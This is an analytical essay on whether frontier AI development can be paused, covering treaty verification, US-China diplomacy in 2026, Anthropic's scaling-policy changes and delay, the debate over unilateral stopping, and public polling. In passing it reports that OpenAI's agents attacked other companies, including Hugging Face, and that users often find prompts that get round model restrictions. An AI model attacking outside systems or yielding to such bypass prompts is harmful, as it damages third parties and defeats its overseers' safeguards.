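Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler plan, in which governments stop the production of new AI chips. Chip factories are huge, fragile and few, so a rival could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that they had shut. That would avoid much of the argument over what happens inside data centres. But existing chips would keep running, so the plan gets weaker the longer governments wait and the more chips are made. The world's stock was growing so fast in 2025 that forecasters expected a tenfold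 increase within two years.

Inspections can expose a secret violation, but they can't stop a country that breaks the agreement openly. To stop such a country, Scher and colleagues rely first on export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and then on unspecified action to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the forbidden project. Such pressure from both superpowers might well succeed against a small country. It would be much less effective against either superpower, since each has nuclear weapons and a seat on the council. If one defected, the other could resume its own development or attempt sabotage.

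Dan Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on threats of sabotage from the start. In their *Superintelligence Strategy*, as Barnett and colleagues summarise it, states use these threats to deter one another from building destabilising AI. This requires less trust than a treaty, but a government that misjudged what a rival's data centre was being used for might start a war.

### The weakest link

Research on algorithms is probably the hardest part of the agreement to police. Unlike a frontier training run, the search for a more efficient method may need only a few chips, and anyone can copy the result in seconds.

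The draft lets an unmonitored group have up to 16 chips. If small discoveries add up to a threefold gain in efficiency each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, one chip could do after about two and a half years what 16 could do at the start. To keep the limit equally strict, inspectors would soon have to account for single chips and eventually for home computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

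Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that an expert panel lower the ceiling whenever a model reaches a known score with less computing than before. This would work for published advances and those that inspectors find, but not for a method that a government keeps secret.

Scher and colleagues think research bans are enforceable partly because few people, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands, have the skills to do the research. Governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. This argument is weaker now than when they published it in November 2025. If Dario Amodei is right that AI models now do much to build their successors, a hidden project would need fewer experts. Inspectors would then have to watch what people ask existing models to do, and Scher and colleagues hoped that halting early would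 avoid such intrusive supervision.

Developers could train models to refuse such work, a measure that Barnett and colleagues rate as ready. But this would not affect models that people have already downloaded, and users have often found prompts that get around models' restrictions.

A secret method becomes most dangerous when someone uses it in a large training run, and the draft would let inspectors check permitted runs for unapproved techniques. Governments enforcing a ban on research therefore need not detect every discovery, provided they know where the chips are. Missing both a much better algorithm and an undeclared data centre, however, would be enough to break the agreement.

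### What Beijing and Washington have said

Asked in September 2026 about Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei's essay also urged Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to stop Chinese firms from renting computing power abroad. The reply is weaker evidence against a mutual halt than it first appears, because China was rejecting a plan that would have kept it behind.

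Other Chinese officials have also spoken of the danger. Castillo and Chan report that the minister of state security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Chinese uses one word for "safety" and "security", so the minister may have had spies and unrest in mind as much as AI escaping human control. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China and the United States should keep AI under human control and discuss rules that could apply worldwide, according to People's Daily Online's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for such rules, Guo said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). None of these officials proposed a limit on training.

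President Trump has been more openly opposed to restraint. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, he said that "whoever wins AI, wins". In the model's terms, this is a belief that *W* is high, which leaves little room for *C*. On the morning of his Washington summit with President Xi Jinping on 24 September, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi urged safeguards at the same summit, as The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026).

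The United States and China have nevertheless kept talking. In May they agreed in Beijing to begin new talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September the United States proposed that each side alert the other to AI incidents, while keeping its chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The summit that month produced a regular dialogue and a channel for such alerts. It was unclear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

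The dialogue's name is misleading. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new term for AI in general, and the official Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither side had agreed to negotiate about superintelligence as campaigners use the word.

In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contained no commitment to slow development. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined the minimum, and he promised the same day not to allow strong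 regulation, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). His government had tightened limits on chip sales to China three days earlier.

The clearest result from Shenzhen concerned weapons. Bessent said both leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither country has explained how this would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

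Scher and colleagues would build up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. An alert channel could be one of the first steps, but two governments that intended to race would also want one, to keep an accident from turning into a war. A concession, such as an offer to let the other side's inspectors into a data centre, would be better evidence of interest in a halt. American chip controls may make such an offer less likely. They limit the hardware China could use in a secret project, but they also widen the gap between the two countries, and in the model a country that falls further behind has more reason to race.

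### Two precedents from arms control

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the international controls on nuclear and chemical weapons as evidence that governments can work together to control dangerous technology. Such agreements have a mixed record, and comparing two treaties may help explain why.

In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They distrusted one another, yet none of the three tested in the atmosphere again. Each could detect the others' explosions from a distance, so the treaty needed no inspectors. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on the inspections needed to check them. France and China did not sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards.

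The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 supports the sceptics. It banned an entire class of weapon but provided no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running an enormous weapons programme. Germ weapons can be developed in buildings that look like ordinary laboratories, and other governments took years to learn how large the programme was.

On this evidence, rivals might keep an agreement on big data centres, because large training runs are more like atmospheric nuclear tests, but cheat on a ban on algorithm research, which is more like biological research. The comparison with the 1963 test ban also understates the difficulty in one respect. Its signatories could keep improving their bombs through underground tests, whereas a halt on frontier AI would require countries to stop improving their systems.

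### Do mitigation and pacing face the same problem?

If China's refusal to stop is a reason not to pause, it may also be a reason not to slow down or spend money on safety. Roussel and colleagues leave out the option of continuing with greater care, though they expect it to be rational in a narrow range of cases. Their formulas can be extended to cover it. Suppose one of two equal countries cuts its risk from 15 to 5 per cent, losing speed in proportion, while its rival does nothing. This is worthwhile only if *C* is above about 6.3, which is lower than the 8.9 needed for a full pause but still high.

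In practice, not all safety measures slow a country down in this way. Protecting a model's weights from theft helps a country keep its lead, so it makes sense whatever the rival does. Testing before release takes some time and money but need not delay research. Governments can adopt such measures on their own, as California and the European Union have done. These measures also make up most of what Washington and Beijing have been willing to discuss.

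A country can slow its AI development alone, or "pace" it, for about as long as its lead over rivals lasts. Amodei estimates that the United States' lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A 60-day waiting period would cause an estimated delay of about four months, which fits within that lead, but Larsen and Dean's cap on research computing would cause a delay of about a year, which would use up all of it. Any longer slowdown needs an agreement, and Amodei accepts that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

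A shared limit on the pace of AI development could be harder to verify than a halt. Under a halt, any large training run would be a violation, and inspectors could look for one by monitoring chips and electricity use. Under a waiting period or a cap on research, the United States and China would keep their data centres running at full power, and the evidence of cheating would be in companies' internal records. Each country's evaluators would need access to those records at the other country's companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States.

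## Whether companies will stop on their own

A company can stop its own work without waiting for a treaty, and the case for risk mitigation depends on its willingness to do so. Under a safety framework, a company promises to hold back a model that crosses a capability threshold before the safeguards are ready. That promise is easy to keep when the safeguards need another week, but a year's delay could let a rival that is a few months behind overtake the company. California can enforce a company's published framework, but the company is allowed to rewrite it.

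### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and set out the precautions each level needed. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's explanation that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic scaled up faster than it could follow its own safety procedures. The promise did not depend on what rivals did, apart from the narrow exception that Simeon Campos criticised. Anthropic revised the policy once in 2024 and twice in 2025, and kept the commitment each time.

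Anthropic dropped its rule for pausing training in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training once a model reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe", a phrase that Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* highlights.

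Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reports that a board member wrote that the company would no longer be tying itself to the mast, a reference to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

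The comparison to Odysseus also shows a flaw in Anthropic's explanation. Odysseus needed the ropes because he expected to be tempted, and a promise to pause is likewise needed most when competition is fierce. Anthropic replies that keeping its promise would have done harm, because less careful companies would have taken the lead. If so, it should not have made the promise in 2023, when it already had competitors.

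People who had trusted the old policy were angry. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, a defender of the change conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause even if other companies did not. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every laboratory's safety promises worthless.

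Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it clearly has no close competitor, or if every close competitor has contained the risk. Neither situation is likely to arise soon. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom be able to show that it has no close competitor. Strong evidence that every competitor had contained the risk would have been hard to find in a year when OpenAI's agents attacked other companies. Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

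Since then, the company has said publicly that developers should be able to stop together. In June it said they should set up a way to slow down or pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, but warned that slowing down alone could backfire, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

Anthropic had refused in February to promise to slow down alone, but in November it did so, delaying the pretraining of its next model for at least six weeks. Amodei said he would postpone it further if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is good evidence that a company will accept a short delay without a rule,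 but weak evidence about a long or expensive one, because investors apparently did not expect six weeks to cost Anthropic much. Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

### What twelve companies have put in writing

Even before February, few companies had promised as much as Anthropic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compared the frameworks that twelve companies had published. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, drawn from the practices of older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score they recorded the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

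Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian company, scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for copying the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 39% |
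| Reducing them | 21% | 54% |
| Deciding and overseeing | 20% | 75% |

Stelling and colleagues' standard requires a company that cannot bring its safeguards up to the required level to commit to pausing development or deployment until it can. Most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about this decision, and did not make clear who would make it or who could veto it. An outsider could not predict from such wording whether a company would stop. Nor could anyone prove afterwards that the company had broken its word, because saying that it "may consider" a pause does not commit it to pausing.

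Several companies also measured risk against what their competitors were doing. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. If each company accepts any risk that adds little to what its rivals already create, one careless company allows all the others to be careless too. Anthropic's February policy moved the company toward this approach.

Two other findings suggest that a company would struggle to stop even if it wanted to. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, so staff who feared a model was too dangerous would have no agreed limit to cite. Few companies had made anyone responsible for raising such concerns. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, although Anthropic scored 75 per cent. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

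The scores depend on the criteria used. Campos, who attacked scaling policies in 2023, is one of the six authors, and the criteria follow a method he and other colleagues had proposed earlier in 2025. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. The gap between 18 and 54 per cent is harder to dismiss, because each practice behind the higher figure was already in use at one or more AI companies.

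They also graded documents, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its documents. Anthropic's 2025 score of 34 per cent would not have predicted that it would give up its unilateral commitment to pause two months later, or that it would delay a training run nine months after that.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses more than a company's published framework. Stelling and colleagues describe an edition with 33 indicators across six areas. The Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and poor grades for the companies help its case. The Index's findings are most persuasive where an assessor that does not campaign for a ban has reached similar ones.

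### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. In 2023, Amodei had signed the Center's warning about extinction. The new statement's signatories say that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". They accept that its rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, but single out Anthropic as the only one that uses a reputation for safety to its advantage.

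*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the Center's three charges against Anthropic: that the company warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Anthropic's own documents prove the second charge, but the signatories overstate it by writing that the company "quietly" weakened its pledges. Anthropic announced the February policy in a public post on the day it took effect and explained some of its thinking there. The charge is also compatible with Anthropic's first place in SaferAI's ranking of twelve companies, since the top company can still be unsafe and Anthropic scored only 34 per cent.

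More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel prize-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Nate Soares of MIRI, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and the leaders of the campaign group PauseAI also signed. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that advocates building AI as fast as possible.

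Soares and Verdon hold opposite views of AI and can't both want Anthropic to stop. Their signatures show that they both distrust the company, but not what the signatories want it to do instead. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said the members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" except the danger of a company that believes its own dominance serves the greater good.

Amodei answers the charge of racing in his essay of 30 November. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which the company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses the market to spread them. He denies that this means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and admits that it has made many mistakes. He also concedes part of the critics' case, writing that his strategy works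 best for the leading company but that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

### Should a careful company stop first?

If a leading company speeds up the whole field, it might do more good by stopping its frontier work. Writers who fear AI argued about this throughout the autumn of 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander started the argument with *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", his name for the view that worried companies, employees and countries should stop work on frontier AI whether or not anyone else does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition, under which even an alignment researcher at the most careful company ought to resign.

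Alexander does not oppose pausing. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which he ranks his preferences. He would most like everyone, including governments, to agree on a mutual pause. Failing that, he wants the companies that take alignment most seriously to arrange a pause among themselves. If that fails too, he does not think the more careful side should give up. He compares SURA to asking good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil.

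His reasoning, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that a global pause is the best plan but governments probably won't agree to one, so much of humanity's chance of survival lies in futures where companies keep building advanced AI. In those futures, a careful company that was ahead could use its lead to do safety work at the most dangerous moment, and release its system just before less careful rivals caught up. If its worried employees had all resigned years earlier, nobody there would be able or willing to do this.

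The plan needs a long enough lead, and a few months may be too short. The careful companies would also have to know how close their rivals were to avoid releasing too early, which would waste the lead, or too late, which would defeat the plan. Until then they would have to race, which leaves everyone less time.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects mainly on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) cites Alexander's earlier advice to prefer methods that favour whoever is right, such as reasoned debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. He groups racing with violence because any company can believe that it is the good one and must therefore build powerful AI first. If all companies act on that belief, they produce the race they fear. Buterin sees little practical difference between Alexander's thoughtful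 plan and an openly nationalistic one, since under both, people who think they are good should build powerful AI as fast as they can. Campos made a similar complaint about scaling policies in 2023.

Pace objects that Alexander's comparisons leave out the danger of what the careful side is building. He imagines drug cartels arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arming itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. If the government foiled the cartels, it would not then reward the citizens. A Ukrainian victory would not put Ukraine at risk of extinction, whereas a careful company that builds a superintelligence might put everyone at risk.

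Mowshowitz is less absolute. He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue, but he accepts Alexander's strongest point, that plans for a world without a global pause matter a great deal. He disagrees with Alexander about the trade-off. He thinks moderate versions of SURA would probably help even if governments never agreed, though he is unsure. He also thinks people who resign while raising the alarm clearly do some good.

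Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic fits that last claim, since Amodei called for a slowdown four days later. But Amodei gave other reasons, and the timing alone cannot show that Coxon changed Amodei's mind.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, who also signed the statement against Anthropic, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. Irving describes a company that announces it has stopped all frontier training runs, and perhaps small-scale capabilities research too, but resumes if others do not follow its example.

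Such a company could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. It would then invite other companies and governments to help it adapt and strengthen the definition. Because a company can stop its own training without an agreement with its rivals, it would also avoid the legal difficulty of coordinating with them, which is one obstacle to Alexander's second choice.

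Irving also argues that it is simpler for a company to stop than to promise to pause if others do. A company that made that promise would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had paused or were about to, and companies seldom act on such evidence. But his own plan has the same problem later, when the company has to decide whether its pause has failed. A rival might say it was thinking about joining, or slow down for its own reasons. Setting a fixed date for that decision would make it easier for the company to stop and to start again, although rivals who knew the date could wait for it.

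Eli Lifland's plan for the United States to pause before negotiating with China applies much the same idea to a whole country.

### Would others follow?

Alexander and Irving disagree partly about how likely a company's rivals are to stop if it does. Roger Dearnaley shows why that matters in a comment on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay. He supposes that AI has about an 80 per cent chance of going well if a careful company develops it quickly and about 60 per cent if a rival does. On those figures, a careful company would make things worse by stopping alone, and he concludes that Anthropic's refusal to stop alone is rational.

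His comparison assumes that nobody follows. Suppose instead that the others might stop too, and that a general halt would give a 95 per cent chance of a good outcome. Stopping is then the better choice if the chance of being followed is greater than

(*R* − *F*) ÷ (95 − *F*)

where *R* is the percentage chance of a good outcome if the company keeps racing, and *F* is the chance if it stops and nobody follows. The first row of the table uses Dearnaley's figures, and the other two change one figure each. All of them are guesses.

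| Case | *R* | *F* | Chance of being followed that makes stopping worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company stops for good | 80 | 60 | Above 57% |
| The company stops for good, but is hardly safer than its rivals | 65 | 60 | Above 14% |
| The company resumes if nobody follows, having lost a little ground | 80 | 78 | Above 12% |

The third row is the best argument for Irving's version. A company that can rejoin the race risks little by leaving it, so the attempt is worthwhile even if it will probably fail. The second row represents the view of critics, such as Mowshowitz, who think Anthropic's safety practices are far from good enough. Someone who agrees with them has much less reason to want Anthropic in front.

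Olle Häggström wants Anthropic to stop unconditionally, so his position does not depend on these numbers. Buterin's moral objection would hold even if racing improved the odds.

No frontier company has stopped all its capability work, so evidence about whether others would follow has to come from smaller steps. Amodei says rivals copy Anthropic. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. In a recent example, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators within days, and the White House has since encouraged similar steps across the industry.

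A promise to pause could set a company back far more than these practices would, and it was the part of Anthropic's example that rivals copied least. By the end of 2025 twelve companies had safety frameworks, partly because governments had asked for them at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but most had left themselves free to decide whether to stop. Anthropic gave up its own commitment two months later, saying that competitors were blazing ahead. After two and a half years, its example had not persuaded enough of them to bind themselves.

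That record concerns promises, though, and an actual halt might have more influence. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's rivals copy its speed as well as its safety practices, so its racing makes them race harder. If he is right, a company that left the race would take some pressure off the others, even if they did not follow. If the others are mainly racing against one another, or against China, its departure would change little.

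A pause can persuade rivals only if they believe it is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would expose a fake pause. Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic had also moved researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a large sacrifice for a pretense. Embedded evaluators could settle such doubts by reporting how the company had been using its chips, but so far Anthropic's rivals have mostly had to take its word.

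The delay is due to end in January 2027. If another company postpones a training run before then and gives Anthropic's example as the reason, Irving's plan will look much more promising. OpenAI's slowdown in August doesn't count, since it came first and OpenAI was responding to a danger in its own models. If nobody follows, the plan will look only slightly less promising, because Anthropic did not ask its rivals to match the delay or say that it would resume if they refused.

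## What the public and governments have supported

If a government ordered all AI companies to stop, none of them would have to choose whether to stop first. Polls suggest that most Americans want more restraint in AI development than there is now, but prefer a slowdown to a halt. Governments have mostly asked for testing, incident reports and common standards. No national government appears to have adopted or formally proposed a moratorium on frontier AI development.

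### Polls on a pause, 2023 to 2025

Soon after the open letter of March 2023, pollsters asked people about the six-month pause. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, lists a YouGov poll in which 58 per cent of respondents strongly supported and 22 per cent somewhat supported "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". That total of 80 per cent looks high, because other accounts of YouGov's polling that year put total support at 58 to 61 per cent, and a survey with more neutral wording found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. Respondents could also have read "some kinds" as whichever AI they liked least.

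In August 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, published a voter survey it had commissioned from YouGov. According to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023), 72 per cent of respondents wanted to slow down the development and use of AI.

The Future of Life Institute commissioned a more detailed poll for its 2025 campaign against superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the answers of 2,000 American adults polled between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Sixty-four per cent opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions. This group comprised the 30 per cent who thought nobody should ever develop it and the 34 per cent who would allow it once someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. Sixteen per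 cent would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action* reports another figure the campaign publicised, the Institute's finding that only 5 per cent of Americans favoured rapid, unregulated development of advanced AI. This probably counts people who preferred that option to the others, not everyone who would accept it. When respondents judged each approach separately, 39 per cent of those who knew least about AI's abilities supported unrestricted development. That group made up 15 per cent of the sample, so its supporters alone were about 6 per cent of all respondents.

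Regulation was more popular than a pause even in this poll. Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, while just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers proved that advanced AI was safe. More than a third must have supported both, although a company cannot develop a system slowly while pausing its development. Rules like those for medicines, and even rules like those for software, also drew more support than the pause. The title of the Institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), correctly puts regulation first.

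### Polls since September 2026

After Amodei's call to slow down, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked a more useful question, because it made people choose. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 per cent chose slowing down. The other two options together drew at most 23 per cent.

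CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. It found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) thought it too fast. The question measures dissatisfaction with the pace, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a halt, a waiting period or only better training for people whose jobs it threatens.

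It is hard to tell whether the events of 2026 changed opinion. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent held this view in February, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. AP-NORC's figure was almost the same, but 16 per cent of Pew's respondents were unsure, whereas nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll gave an opinion. Among people with an opinion, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was 75 per cent in Pew's poll and 65 per cent in AP-NORC's. *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (Çelebi, 2026) reports a May YouGov poll for *The Economist*, whose figure was higher than Pew's or AP-NORC's published total. A reliable trend would require the same pollster to ask the same question again.

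People also have reasons for caution that differ from those of most pause campaigners. Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but when asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A law that preserved jobs but let companies build superintelligence might satisfy some of this majority, while a treaty that prevented superintelligence but did not preserve jobs might satisfy others.

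### How wording and sponsors affect the answer

Public support differs widely depending on whether a poll asks about a pause, a ban or regulation. The table also includes a Fox News poll that asked registered voters to choose between careful and rapid AI development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

| What respondents supported | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe, judged separately | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Just under two-thirds |
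| Stopping powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, as one of four options | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 30% |
| Slowing down, as one of the same four options | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 47% |
| Never developing superhuman AI | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 30% |
| Never developing it, or doing so only once it is confirmed safe | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 64% |
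| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 86% |
| Careful development, rather than rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | Balara, December 2025 | About 80% |

Support for a stop was less than half as high when people could choose a slowdown instead. This suggests that many people who accept a pause when asked only about that would be content with something milder. The two questions differ in other ways too. The pause in Quinnipiac's question would end once somebody could evaluate the systems, a lower standard than proof of safety, so it should have been easier to support.

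The result for independent standards is particularly convincing because only 9 per cent were opposed even though the question stated the downside. The Fox News question gave a benefit for each side, managing risks or staying ahead of China, but no downside to being careful, so its result does not show 80 per cent support for losing the lead to China.

Poll sponsors can influence answers through the information they provide first. Before answering questions about the benefits and risks of superhuman AI, respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll read that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that supporters expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks. Most people would need some explanation of such an unfamiliar idea, but this one included the campaigners' most alarming forecast.

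Even so, independent pollsters have found similar caution. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute found that 72 per cent of respondents wanted to slow AI down, and three years later Quinnipiac found that 77 per cent wanted to slow or stop it. Sponsorship seems to have affected which results became well known more than the results themselves. The independent polls mostly asked about AI in general, so the evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence still comes largely from an organisation that campaigns for one.

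A pollster could separate these effects by randomly assigning people to questions about a pause, a ban or licences, keeping the rest of the wording identical, and giving half of each group the campaigners' description. The polls in the table differ in date, sample and answer choices, so they can show that the request affects support but not exactly how much.

### What governments have agreed to

Governments first discussed the subject together at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks, but set no limit on development.

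The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to a conditional pause. Sixteen companies promised to define what levels of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. But the companies chose the levels themselves, and no government could enforce the promise. Most of the frameworks that SaferAI graded the following year were much vaguer about stopping.

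By September 2026, officials were asking for binding rules. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, published an open letter two days after Amodei's essay. *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (Global Issues, 2026) summarises the letter, in which Türk called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and welcomed Amodei's proposal to slow down. He wanted countries with frontier AI companies to verify what the models could do and to require the companies to check their effects on human rights and report serious incidents. The civil society coalition that demanded a global moratorium two weeks later shared many of his concerns about human rights, but the summary of his letter mentions no moratorium.

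On 21 September, leaders from Europe, Africa, Asia, North America and Australia issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published. They made three requests:

1. Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise.
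3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The third request includes one thing a pause would need, someone to tell governments when a model has become too dangerous. But the leaders proposed a meeting at that point, not a halt, and asked countries only to explore the idea.

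Counts of the appeal's supporters vary. The Finnish version has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries the next day, and leaders could still join. The Finnish list does not include the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to a global agreement, or Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit.

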